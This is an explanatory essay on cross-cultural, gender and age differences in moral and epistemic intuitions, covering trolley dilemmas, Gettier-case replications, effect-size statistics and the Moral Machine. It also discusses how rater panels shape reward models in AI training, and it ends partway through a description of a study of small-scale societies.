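# Do Moral Judgments Differ Between Demographic Groups, and Can a Panel of Raters Represent Them?

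## What is compared, and how differences between groups are measured

Moral judgments are verdicts that an act, a rule or a person is right or wrong, permissible or forbidden, good or bad. Psychologists and philosophers collect these verdicts from ordinary people and compare them across countries, genders, ages and income groups. One branch of this work, experimental moral philosophy, emerged in the last decade of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, but interest in such differences is ancient. Herodotus tells how the Persian emperor Darius appalled some Greeks by asking what price would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and appalled some Indians by asking what would persuade them to burn theirs.

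Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' responses, and then train the systems on those judgments. If people of different backgrounds judge differently, the choice of raters affects what a system learns to do. How much this choice matters depends on the size and kind of the differences, both of which are easy to misjudge.

### Moral, normative and epistemic judgments

Researchers often elicit judgments with a vignette, a short description of a case that ends in a question. The best-known moral vignettes are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) presented three of these dilemmas to 70,000 people. In one, a man stands by the railway as an empty boxcar rolls out of control towards five people. He can flip a switch to send it down a side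 track, where it will kill one person instead. Participants were asked what he should do.

An answer to that question is a moral judgment. It is also a normative judgment, which is any verdict about what someone ought to do or believe. Many normative judgments are not moral. Suppose Maria wants above all to catch her train. The bus to the station is quicker than walking but often breaks down, and she has time to walk. Most people would presumably say she ought to walk, but nobody would think it immoral to take the bus.

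An epistemic intuition is an immediate judgment about whether someone in a described case knows something or is justified in believing it. Many of the vignettes here are Gettier cases, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which a person has good grounds for a belief that is true only by luck. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe describes a case in which a mayor signs a contract believing it will help people. Someone has secretly swapped it for a different contract, which by coincidence also helps people. Participants tend to say the mayor did not know that he would be helping.

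### How researchers run the studies

Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, ran a small, fairly typical study. They paid 107 people in the UK £1 each to take part through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Everyone read four dilemmas in random order. Two were versions of the switch case. In the other two, the participant could save the five by pushing a large person off a footbridge into the path of the train. For each dilemma, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the action morally acceptable, then said how likely they would be to do it themselves. The researchers excluded six people who failed an attention check, a question about the colour of the sky to which the required answer was "green", and seven who were not culturally English, which left 94.

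For a Chinese sample, also of 94, one bilingual speaker translated the text into Mandarin and another translated it back, and the researchers repeated this until the result matched the original. The Chinese participants were less willing to act than the English ones, but the two groups' estimates of what other people would accept did not differ significantly. With the same people and dilemmas, the cultural gap was clear under one question and too small to detect under the other. A report that two cultures "differ on the trolley problem" is therefore incomplete without the wording of the question.

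Some researchers ask about behaviors directly instead of presenting a story. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 37,653 people in 39 countries whether they personally believed that divorce, gambling, abortion and five other behaviors were morally acceptable. *Putting Within-Country Political Differences in (Global) Perspective* later used this survey to compare American parties with other nations.

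The results depend on who answers as well as on what the researchers ask. Awad and colleagues gathered their data from volunteers who came across a popular website. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in an optional questionnaire, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Comparing Japan with France in these data therefore leans towards comparing young, educated men from the two countries.

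Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a vignette, but not to a nationality or a gender. This makes it harder to infer causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and no amount of recruiting fixes it. In Jiang and Harvey's study, the Chinese participants had a mean age of 27 and about two thirds were women, while the English participants had a mean age of 40 and half were women. Age or gender could therefore explain some of the difference between the cultures. Jiang and Harvey find it unclear how this would explain their result, but they cannot rule it out with this design.

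### Differences in degree and in direction

Two groups differ in degree when they rank the options in the same order but differ in how strongly they favour one, and in direction when they rank the options in opposite orders. Darius's Greeks and Indians differed in direction. The invented figures below show how each pattern might look if researchers asked two groups whether to tell a friend that her husband is unfaithful.

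| Kind of difference | Group | Tell her | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| In degree | A | 80% | 20% |
| In degree | B | 60% | 40% |
| In direction | A | 60% | 40% |
| In direction | B | 40% | 60% |

The gap between the groups is 20 percentage points in both cases. With 100 people in each group, a standard test would find either gap statistically significant, meaning that a gap this large would rarely occur by chance if the groups did not differ in the wider population. But a significant result does not show whether the groups differ in degree or in direction, and this matters for a panel. When they differ in degree, most people in both groups would tell the friend, and a mixed panel will reach that verdict whatever the proportion from each group. When they differ in direction, the panel's verdict depends on how many members come from each group.

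Awad and colleagues found that people in all 42 countries endorsed the sacrifice most often in the switch case and least often on the footbridge, though the levels of endorsement varied a good deal from country to country. Knobe argues, in his dispute with Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich over how far philosophical intuitions vary, that the same result can be evidence of both a difference and a shared pattern. That seems right, but whether the countries differ only in degree depends on what one counts as the options. If the options are the cases, the countries differ only in degree, because they all rank the cases in the same order. But they probably differ in direction on whether to push the man off the footbridge. Average endorsement there was 51%, with substantial variation between countries, so majorities in some countries almost certainly favoured pushing and majorities in others opposed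 it.

An apparent reversal between cultures can also come from the details of the story participants are given. Knobe describes a cross-cultural study by Robbins and colleagues on whether people think an agent intentionally brings about a side effect he foresees. Americans are more likely to say so when the side effect is harmful than when it is helpful, but people in some cultures showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suspected that the story was responsible, because in some places the agent was a High Chief. When they made him a commoner for participants in Samoa and Vanuatu, people were far less inclined to call the helpful side effect intentional. The reversal appears to come from deference to chiefs rather than from a different idea of what it means to act intentionally.

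### How large a difference is

Significance depends on sample size. A gap of one percentage point, 51% against 50%, becomes significant once each group has about 20,000 people. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared 60 countries in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and found many significant differences. They remark that this is not surprising with an average of 1,438 people per country.

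A measure of the size of a difference between groups has to be independent of the number of people in them. The usual choice is Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. A *d* of 0.5 means that the two averages are half a standard deviation apart.

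Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015), in *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants and found that women had a stronger inclination than men to judge acts by whether they conform to moral norms, with *d* = 0.57. On an invented 100-point scale, *d* would be 0.57 if one group averaged 60.7, the other averaged 55, and the standard deviation within each was 10, because the gap of 5.7 points divided by 10 is 0.57. This example also assumes that the answers in each group follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

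The two curves overlap by about 78%. They cross at 57.85, halfway between the averages. About 38.8% of the lower group scores above that point, and about the same percentage of the higher group scores below it. Adding the two percentages gives the overlap.

One can also compare the groups by picking a person at random from each and seeing who scores higher. The difference between two such people averages 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 14 because scores vary within both groups. The person from the group with the higher average scores higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

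The share of variance is the fraction of variation in answers that group membership accounts for. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so within each group it is 100. If the groups are of equal size, each group's average lies 2.85 points from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 2.85 squared, or about 8.1. Membership therefore accounts for 8.1 of the total 108.1, or about 7.5%. The remaining 92.5% is disagreement among people of the same group.

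The proviso about equal size matters because the share of variance explained depends on the groups' relative sizes as well as the gap between them. If the higher group made up only a tenth of the sample, the same gap would account for less than 3% of the variance. A finding that "demographics explain little" is therefore compatible with a large gap between a small group and everyone else.

These figures all describe the same gap, and a writer can make it sound large or small by choosing among them. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, cautions against relying on the usual labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8). The labels are arbitrary, and an intervention that reliably reduced suicides with a *d* of only 0.1 would have large consequences. It is better to ask what a given *d* means in the case at hand. If a score above 50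 on the invented scale counts as approval, about 86% of the higher group and 69% of the lower group approve. If both averages were 8 points lower, *d* would still be 0.57, and the overlap and share of variance would also be unchanged, but approval would be about 61% in the higher group and 38% in the lower, so a majority would approve in only one of them.

The overlap between two groups' answers doesn't show whether the groups take opposite sides, so a reader also needs to know where on the scale each group falls. Hanel and colleagues report that Indians' and Libyans' answers on trust in science overlap by only 42%, yet both groups on average score above the midpoint. Both trust science, but Libyans trust it much more. On whether things like homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, answers from Pakistan and the Netherlands overlap by 6%, and the medians, 1.1 and 7.1 on a ten-point scale,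 fall on opposite sides of the midpoint.

The conversions from *d* to overlap and to the 66% figure assume that both groups' ratings form bell curves of equal width. When they don't, the results are biased in unknown ways, according to *Standardized Differences*, a guide to the effectsize statistics package. Moral ratings often violate this assumption. In 28 of the 60 countries that Hanel and colleagues compared, the median answer on whether domestic violence is justifiable was the lowest the scale allows, which means at least half the answers were at one end of the scale. The resulting error may still be small. Hanel and colleagues also calculated similarity by a method that does not need the assumption, and the two sets of figures differed by only 2% on average.

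### From a rating to an AI system's behaviour

Judgments enter the training of AI systems through raters who compare responses. Suppose a user asks whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home against his wishes. The system produces two responses, one focused on the father's right to decide and the other on what the family can bear. A rater reads both and picks the better one. The raters make up the rater panel, and their recorded choices are the preference data.

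Raters cannot read everything a system will produce, so the developer uses the preference data to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses raters would choose. The reward model expresses this prediction as a score, and the formula that commonly links choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. The system then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. After this training, the system tends to give the kinds of answers the raters preferred, including on questions no rater saw.

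Group differences can be lost or magnified during this process. A rater may choose a response because it is clearer or better informed, in which case her moral views hardly affect the choice. The simplest kind of reward model also receives no information about who made which choice. If 60% of the panel prefers the response about the father's rights, that response gets the higher score, and training pushes the system towards it. The score would be the same whether the other 40% were spread evenly through the population or all came from one community.

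This raises two questions. The first is how much moral judgments differ between demographic groups, in degree and in direction, and whether they differ more than epistemic intuitions do. The second is whether a panel of raters can represent the people it was drawn from once a developer has pooled the raters' answers into a single score.

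## Epistemic intuitions across demographic groups

Epistemic intuitions are a useful comparison for moral judgments because researchers collect both with vignettes. In one Gettier case, similar to that of the mayor and the swapped contract, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he believes that she drives an American car. He does not know that a thief has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American.

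Bob's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, which is enough for knowledge on an old analysis. But his grounds concern a car Jill no longer has, and he would have believed the same thing if she had bought a Toyota. Most philosophers conclude that Bob doesn't know, and that the old analysis is therefore false. They rarely argue that Bob doesn't know, because they find it obvious. If it is obvious only to people of a certain background, the case against the old analysis looks much weaker.

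### The Rutgers experiments

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked students at Rutgers University in New Jersey whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Among students they classed as Western, 26% said he really knows, compared with majorities of the East Asian students (57%) and of the students with family origins in the Indian subcontinent (61%).

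The three philosophers had predicted the East Asian result. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues had argued that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners attend more to causes. Bob's situation closely resembles a case of ordinary knowledge, but the wrong car caused his belief.

The researchers also tried a story in which a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, though he has no idea that this has happened. East Asian students were less willing than Western students to say that Charles knows the temperature. The researchers suspected that this was because nobody else in his community shares the ability. They wrote a version in which scientists sent by the community's elders do the rewiring, and another in which a meteor gives the same ability to everyone on an island. Neither version produced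 a significant difference between the groups.

In the zebra story, Mike correctly identifies a zebra at the zoo, but he couldn't have told it apart from a cleverly painted mule. In the cancer story, Jim believes on good evidence that nicotine alone doesn't cause cancer. Tobacco companies could have faked the evidence, but they didn't. The table gives the share of each group who answered "really knows", with the numbers of students.

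| Story | Western | East Asian | Indian subcontinent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the car | 26% (17 of 66) | 57% (13 of 23) | 61% (14 of 23) |
| Temperature, rock | 32% (61 of 189) | 12% (3 of 25) | – |
| Temperature, elders | 35% (77 of 217) | 25% (5 of 20) | – |
| Temperature, island | 20% (2 of 10) | 32% (10 of 31) | – |
| Zebra | 31% (19 of 62) | – | 50% (12 of 24) |
| Cancer | 11% (7 of 66) | – | 30% (7 of 23) |

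The team also recruited adults in downtown New Brunswick, New Jersey, by offering them McDonald's gift certificates. In a similar zebra story, 33% of those who had never attended college said the man knows the animal is a zebra, compared with 12% of those who had.

The researchers also tested whether some groups took "really knows" to mean "feels sure". They described a man who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and who is right about half the time. Almost nobody in any group said that he knew, even when the coin did land heads. This makes it less likely that the groups' answers differed because they understood the phrase differently. It also suggests, as the researchers acknowledged, that the groups share at least part of a concept of knowledge.

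Philosophers paid most attention to the cultural results. Kim and Yuan, in *Cross-cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US*, write that the idea that epistemic intuitions are arbitrary has "haunted" epistemology ever since. But the samples were too small to support that idea. If two of the 13 East Asian students who credited Bob with knowledge had answered differently, that answer would no longer have had an East Asian majority. All the students also lived in the United States, which made them an odd sample for learning about Asia.

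The published p-values are also too low. Fisher's exact test, which the three philosophers used, should add the probability of the observed result to that of every more extreme one, but their figures match the probability of the observed result alone. Recalculated from the counts in the table, the p-value for the East Asian result on the car story is about 0.008, which is still significant. The p-value for the zebra result rises from 0.0499 to about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

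### What happened when others repeated them

Three studies failed to reproduce the differences. Kim and Yuan (2015), in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition*, repeated the story about Bob. Hamid Seyedsayamdost (2015) repeated more of the original stories, collected answers from two online and two in-person sources, and looked for differences by socioeconomic status as well as ethnicity. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues (2013) asked people whether the belief in a Gettier case was justified, as well as whether it was knowledge. The question about justification matters because someone who denies that Bob knows may think his evidence is poor, in which case the answer doesn't count against the old analysis.

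A difference as large as the original one should have been easy to detect, so the replications' failure to find it is good evidence against it. A study with 60 people in each group would detect a gap of 57% against 26% about 94% of the time. The reversal that made the original result famous was probably an accident of a small sample, though the replications don't exclude a gap of a few points.

In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Edouard Machery and colleagues compared Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. They then collected answers at 24 sites in 23 countries, in 17 languages, for *The Gettier intuition from South America to Asia* (2017). According to Kim and Yuan, people around the world turned out to share the intuition that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

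The larger study had 2,230 participants, an average of about 93 per site. With 93 people, an estimated percentage can easily be off by ten points in either direction. A sample of that size is enough to show that a verdict is widespread, but not that it is equally common everywhere. *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery, 2021) includes the study in a list of those reporting demographic differences, and gives the features as personality, age and how reflectively people think, but not culture.

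### Shared patterns in East Asia

Intuitions about knowledge might vary more outside Gettier cases. To test this, Kim and Yuan chose three odd findings from American research and looked for them in South Korea, Taiwan and mainland China. They reasoned that if even these recur, people probably have much else in common.

The first quirk concerns lottery tickets. Abigail sees a man with a ticket and correctly says that it's a losing one. In another version, she sees a striped animal at the zoo and correctly says that it's a real zebra, not a painted mule. Only 11% of American participants said that she knows the ticket is a losing one, while 78% said that she knows the animal is a zebra. This is strange if knowing something means being very likely to be right about it, since a lottery ticket is almost certain to lose. The same pattern appeared in Korea and Taiwan. Only one of the 19 Taiwanese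 participants who read about the ticket said that Abigail knows.

As with the trolley cases in Awad and colleagues' study, the countries ranked the cases in the same order, but their majorities did not always give the same answer. When Abigail saw the zebra in a field beside a farm, 73% of Americans said she knew what it was, but fewer than half of the Koreans did. Kim and Yuan correctly point out that Koreans' answers to the farm and zoo stories did not differ significantly from each other, but Koreans and Americans still differed on the farm story.

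The second quirk is that people's moral views affect whom they credit with knowledge. Sam pumps water to local farms. He hears on the radio that a chemical in the water may kill the crops, says he doesn't care, and keeps pumping. The crops die, but a fungus in the pump killed them, and the chemical was never there. Asked whether Sam knew the crops would die, Americans gave an average of 4.86 on a seven-point scale. When the chemical was supposed to help the crops and a fungus made them thrive, the average was 3.05. In both versions, Sam has equally good evidence and is right only by luck.

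Koreans showed this asymmetry in all three of Kim and Yuan's original stories. The 830 Chinese participants showed it in only one, a version of the story about the mayor and the swapped contract. Kim and Yuan then wrote two new stories, and another 434 Chinese participants showed the asymmetry in both. They say that this "speaks decisively" for a shared intuition that varies between cases in a culturally distinct way. That seems too strong. The new stories show that Chinese participants can exhibit the asymmetry, but two of the original three failed to produce it, and one of those two failed again in the second study. The asymmetry clearly exists in both places, but there may well be a real cultural difference in how far it extends.

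In the story that failed twice in the Chinese studies, an office secretary overhears the mayor's conversation. The first group of participants did not show the Gettier intuition about him. Kim and Yuan then changed the secretary's name and added to the question that he knew "as he heard the conversation", and the second group did show the intuition. Kim and Yuan think the added words drew attention to the fact that he overheard talk of a contract that someone later swapped. If so, a few words changed people's verdicts within one country by more than many of the reported differences between countries.

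The third quirk is that people sometimes say someone knows a thing they don't believe. In one example, Kate has studied for a history exam and recited the date of Queen Elizabeth's death that morning. During the exam she panics, decides she is guessing, and writes the correct year. Many Americans say she knew the date but deny that she believed it, and Kim and Yuan report a pattern consistent with this among their East Asian participants.

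Translation could in principle undermine all of these comparisons. The Korean verb that Kim and Yuan used for "know" can also mean "believe". They argue that participants read it as "know" because the other option used a verb for merely believing, and the two options would otherwise have meant the same thing. The large gap between the lottery and zoo answers supports their argument.

The reason for this wide agreement is less clear. Nagel holds that attributing knowledge is a basic part of the arguably innate human ability to infer other people's mental states. Michael Hannon argues that every community needs a concept of knowledge to identify good informants or serve some similar purpose. Both explanations predict agreement on ordinary cases, but they don't obviously predict that Koreans and Americans would both be reluctant to attribute knowledge in cases about lottery tickets.

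### When being wrong would be costly

Some philosophers believe that how much evidence a person needs to know something depends on what is at stake. Suppose Anna has checked once that she turned the oven off. In one version of the story, a mistake would mean a dry cake, and in the other it would mean a house fire. If stakes matter, one check might be enough for her to know the oven is off in the first version but not in the second.

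David Rose and colleagues (2019) tested whether ordinary people treat knowledge as sensitive to stakes, using 19 sites in 16 countries. Kim and Yuan report that the study found they do not. Culture made little difference, but philosophers stood out because many of them have the opposite intuition.

But the result depends on how researchers ask the question. They can state how much evidence Anna has and ask whether she knows (an "evidence-fixed" question), or ask how much evidence she would need (an "evidence-seeking" question), such as how many times she must check before she knows that the oven is off. In *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025) put both kinds of question to 17 populations in 11 countries, speaking 14 languages and including indigenous populations that nobody had tested before. Across cultures, they found evidence that stakes affected answers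 to evidence-seeking questions, but no evidence that stakes affected answers to evidence-fixed ones.

Porter and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about when they should ascribe knowledge conflict with how they actually ascribe it. A simpler explanation may be that people who are asked "how many times must she check?" answer how many times Anna ought to check, which sensibly depends on whether the house might burn down. If so, the two questions elicit different normative judgments, only one of which is about knowledge. Under either explanation, a researcher who used one question in Morocco and the other in Japan would find a large apparent cultural difference that came entirely from the wording.

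Machery, one of Porter's co-authors, also leads the Geography of Philosophy Project, which studies the concepts of knowledge, understanding and wisdom in eight regions. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Geography of Philosophy Reaches Across Cultures, Languages, Religions*, he describes variation but a "surprising amount of convergence". One striking difference he mentions is that people in some South American cultures think only a shaman can know the future. They also think a lie must concern something the speaker could know, so they think differently about lying about the future. They may have the same concept of knowledge as other people and disagree only about who can know the future, much as the Samoans in Knobe's example had different expectations of a chief.

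### Zebras in India

The zebra result is the only cultural difference from 2001 that has held up, although the original finding looks unimpressive when one recalculates its significance. Seyedsayamdost had too few Indian participants to test it. Researchers later repeated the experiment in a preregistered study. They compared 204 people in India with 211 white Americans, after excluding those who failed a demanding attention check or did not meet strict criteria about where they and their families came from. Of the Indians, 55.9% said that Mike really knows the animal is a zebra, compared with 41.7% of the Americans.

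The majorities in the two groups gave opposite answers, but both groups were close to evenly split, and nationality accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers. Poor English is unlikely to explain the difference, because the figure was even higher, at 61.7%, among the Indian participants who reported English as a native language.

A study with one story cannot show whether Indians are less moved by the thought of a painted mule or simply more willing to say that people know things. John Waterman and colleagues (2018) used two versions of a story about a man looking at a jaguar in a zoo. The second version adds that leopards look very like jaguars and that an inexperienced crew has just replaced the signs. These doubts lowered Americans' willingness to say that he knew the animal was a jaguar by *d* = 1.43 and Indians' by *d* = 0.6. A general readiness to say "knows" would have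 affected both versions, so it does not easily account for the smaller drop among Indians.

Only the zebra story divides the groups, perhaps because Bob is right by luck, while Mike is looking at a zebra in good light with no painted mules nearby. The story only reminds the reader that Mike could, in principle, be wrong. The team that repeated the zebra experiment suggests that doubt about the senses is a familiar theme in Western philosophy and much less so in classical Indian thought. That may explain the difference, but the debates of the Nyaya school are only distantly connected to how people answer a paid online survey. The team did not test whether the participants had absorbed anything from either tradition, so the difference is better established than its cause.

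### Gender and age

*Gender and Philosophical Intuition* (Buckwalter and Stich, 2010) collects evidence that men and women respond differently to philosophical thought experiments. The most striking evidence came from Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who gave a Gettier case to students in Canada. In the story, a burglar takes Peter's watch from his table while he is in the shower and leaves a cheap plastic one in its place. When asked whether Peter really knows that there is a watch on the table, 41% of the men and 71% of the women said yes. For a second story, with a female protagonist, the figures were 36% and 75%.

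These gaps are as large as the cultural one in the car story, and the groups again fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. The gaps have also been about as hard to replicate. When Starmans and Friedman later recruited people in public places in New York, roughly half of the men and half of the women said the character had knowledge.

Other gaps on Buckwalter and Stich's list are less radical than they look. In one story, George reasons that he can't be a disembodied brain in a virtual world, because he can see his legs. Women agreed more strongly than men that George knows this, with averages of 6.72 and 5.62 on a seven-point scale. The effect size is conventionally large (*d* = 0.81), but both averages are well above the midpoint, so the two groups differed in how strongly they agreed, not in whether they agreed. The sample was also small, with only 24 men and 39 women.

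Buckwalter and Stich gathered their evidence by writing to researchers to ask whether they knew of any gender differences, and several went back to old data to look. This is a reasonable way to find out whether such differences ever appear, but it can't reliably show how common they are, because a search through enough experiments will turn up some by chance. Buckwalter and Stich acknowledge that many comparisons showed no difference and say they know of no good way to predict where one will appear. Toni Adleberg, Morgan Thompson and Eddy Nahmias later retested many of the same scenarios and found little sign of the differences.

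This undercuts Buckwalter and Stich's conjecture that some women leave philosophy because their intuitions differ from those their teachers treat as obvious. At Rutgers, women made up 46% of enrolments in introductory philosophy courses but only 26% in graduate courses. Buckwalter and Stich never claimed that these figures favoured their explanation over others, and if most of the gaps in intuition don't exist, they can explain little of the difference in enrolment.

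The main evidence on age comes from a study of fake-barn cases by David Colaço and colleagues (2014). In these cases, a man drives through countryside full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By luck, he looks at the only real barn and thinks "that's a barn". Many philosophers deny that he knows it. Participants were generally willing to say that he does, but older participants were less willing than younger ones. A single study of this kind can't separate the effect of growing older from the effect of being born earlier.

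### Philosophers and everyone else

Training in philosophy may matter more than any of the characteristics above. Starmans and Friedman (2020) ran two studies, with 1,174 and 947 participants, comparing philosophers with academics in other disciplines and with people outside universities. The two groups of non-philosophers made similar judgments, and both attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases where philosophers did not. Reminding participants that the person in the story might be mistaken made both groups less willing to attribute knowledge, but did not have this effect on philosophers.

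This is probably compatible with the finding that people everywhere share the Gettier intuition, because Gettier cases differ from one another. About a quarter of Western students at Rutgers thought that Bob knew about Jill's car, while about half of the New Yorkers thought that the protagonists in Starmans and Friedman's stories had knowledge. So people in most countries deny knowledge in some cases, while in others ordinary people grant it and philosophers don't.

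Nichols, Stich and Weinberg (2003) found that people who had taken three or more philosophy courses judged a brain-in-a-vat story differently from those who had taken few or none. Philosophy courses might change people's intuitions or drive away those whose intuitions don't fit, and it remains unsettled which explains the difference. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same students before their first course and after their last, and keep track of those who left in between.

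## Moral judgments across cultures

### Sacrificial dilemmas

Besides the switch and footbridge cases, Awad and colleagues asked people in 42 countries about a loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five people and only the body of the one person on it stops the boxcar from reaching them. As in the footbridge case, his death is the means of saving the others, but nobody has to touch him. Averaged across countries, 81% of participants endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the order was the same in every country.

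The level of approval varies much more. According to the Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020), 82% of German participants approved of flipping the switch, and most Western countries were similar, but only 58% of Chinese participants approved. On the footbridge, 66% of Vietnamese participants approved of pushing the man, compared with 49% in Germany and 32% in China. These are only examples, so the full range may be wider, but they show that the majority view on pushing differs between countries.

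In small studies, the order of the cases by endorsement sometimes seems to vary between countries too. Many Labs 2, an earlier project, collected answers to all three cases in 19 countries. In two of them, participants endorsed the sacrifice more often in the loop case than in the switch case, but neither result was significant, and the median sample in those countries was 39 people per dilemma.

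Awad and colleagues used sample size to separate cultural differences from this kind of noise. If countries differ only by chance, their results should converge as samples grow. Their results did converge for the gap between the switch and loop cases. But the gap between the loop and footbridge cases varied more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones, which is hard to explain by chance. So culture seems to affect how people feel about pushing someone, but to have little effect on how they distinguish the switch case from the loop case.

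Awad and colleagues attribute the universal order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. Jiang and Harvey object that Awad and colleagues offer no evidence for this. The objection is fair, because every culture prohibits some kinds of killing, and a norm that exists everywhere would also produce the same order everywhere.

The differences in level do not divide neatly between East and West, since Vietnam's figure for the footbridge is well above Germany's. Awad and colleagues note that Americans are among the most willing to sacrifice in the West, while Chinese and Japanese participants are among the least willing in Asia. The many researchers who compared Americans with Chinese or Japanese participants may therefore have overestimated the general difference between East and West. Some differences have also failed to replicate. Arutyunova and colleagues (2016) found Russians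 less willing to sacrifice than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but Ahlenius and Tännsjö, with a larger sample, found no such gap between Russians and Americans.

Awad and colleagues' preferred explanation is relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Western participants in earlier experiments had judged people who endorse sacrifice to be less trustworthy. Where friends are hard to replace, people may avoid expressing or even holding an opinion that could drive them away. Across the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, its correlation with willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 in the switch case, 0.56 in the loop case and 0.64 in the footbridge case. The association remained after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity.

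This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the correlations make it look. The pattern comes mostly from Asian countries, and the reported p-values are consistent with a sample of only six of them. Awad and colleagues also concede that the opposite prediction would have been reasonable, because people who can easily change partners might compete harder to seem trustworthy. The Chinese participants in Jiang and Harvey's study were less willing to act than the English ones, although their estimates of other people's approval were not significantly lower. So if they held back for fear of disapproval, it was probably because disapproval has worse consequences for them than for the English participants.

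The evidence for collectivism, the more familiar explanation, is weaker. *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Hartanto and Tiong, 2022) reports an attempt to repeat some well-known American experiments in 45 countries. The study had more than 27,000 participants, according to Karl Landsteiner Private University's *Moral dilemma is solved similarly worldwide* (2022). It found no strong association between a collectivist or individualist outlook and judgments of the dilemmas.

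The American experiments had tested the effect of personal force, where the agent kills with his own muscles, for example by pushing someone. Bago and colleagues found that personal force affected moral judgments in every cultural cluster. In the United States and other Western countries, its effect also depended on whether the agent intended the harm. The evidence for this was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters, where the result changed with the rules for excluding participants. The aversion to pushing people therefore looks universal, though its dependence on intent may not be.

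Living in a small, close-knit community doesn't predict how people judge moral dilemmas either. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a research review, describes a study in which indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice for the greater good among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

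### The Moral Machine

Awad and his collaborators had built their website, the Moral Machine, mainly to ask about self-driving cars. A larger team led by Awad published the results on cars in 2018 as *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors saw a car that could not stop in time and chose whom it should kill. For example, it might stay on course and hit two elderly pedestrians, or swerve into a barrier and kill a child inside. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people on each side, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether the potential victims were people or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

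Someone who spares a young woman over two old men might care about her age or her sex, and a single answer cannot show which. But the website generated the scenarios at random, so over many answers the other features balance out. The researchers could then estimate how much a feature such as being young raised a character's chance of being spared. Their data included about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

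The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The team grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and several mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster includes much of Latin America. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Participants from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and participants from more unequal countries gave more weight to social status when choosing whom to spare.

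Most of these differences are in degree. Some groups favor the young less strongly, but they still favor them, and only an unusual mixture of countries would reverse the three strongest worldwide preferences. The clusters deserve some suspicion, because this kind of sorting procedure will produce groups from almost any data. A label like "Eastern" can also hide a lot of variation, as the differences within Asia on the footbridge dilemma show.

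The team suggested that participants from collectivist countries spared the young less often because their cultures emphasise respect for elders. This explanation is plausible, and it doesn't contradict Bago and colleagues' finding about collectivism, since the standard trolley cases don't specify anyone's age. But it is an interpretation of a correlation between countries, which differ in many other ways.

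The forty million answers do not come from a representative sample. As in the trolley study, participants selected themselves, and many were young, educated men. The number of answers makes the estimates precise for the kind of person who visits such a website, but they are little guide to the views of, say, a Pakistani farmer who has never seen it. People also disagree about whether cars should be programmed to follow the results.

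### Accidents and intentions

An ethnographer reported that among the Nivkh, hunter-gatherers of eastern Siberia, a clan had to avenge the killing of a member whether or not the killer had meant it. This seems unjust to a reader used to modern Western law, which distinguishes murder from accidental killing. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested how far people in different societies make this distinction.

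Researchers interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale and traditional, including the Hadza and the Himba in Africa and the villagers of Yasawa in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. Participants heard stories in which someone hits another person, poisons a village well, takes a bag that isn't his or breaks a food taboo. In some versions he acts deliberately, and in others by accident, for instance because he mistakes the bag for his own. Other versions leave out his intention and mention only whether he had a motive. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much he deserved punishment and what it would do to his reputation.

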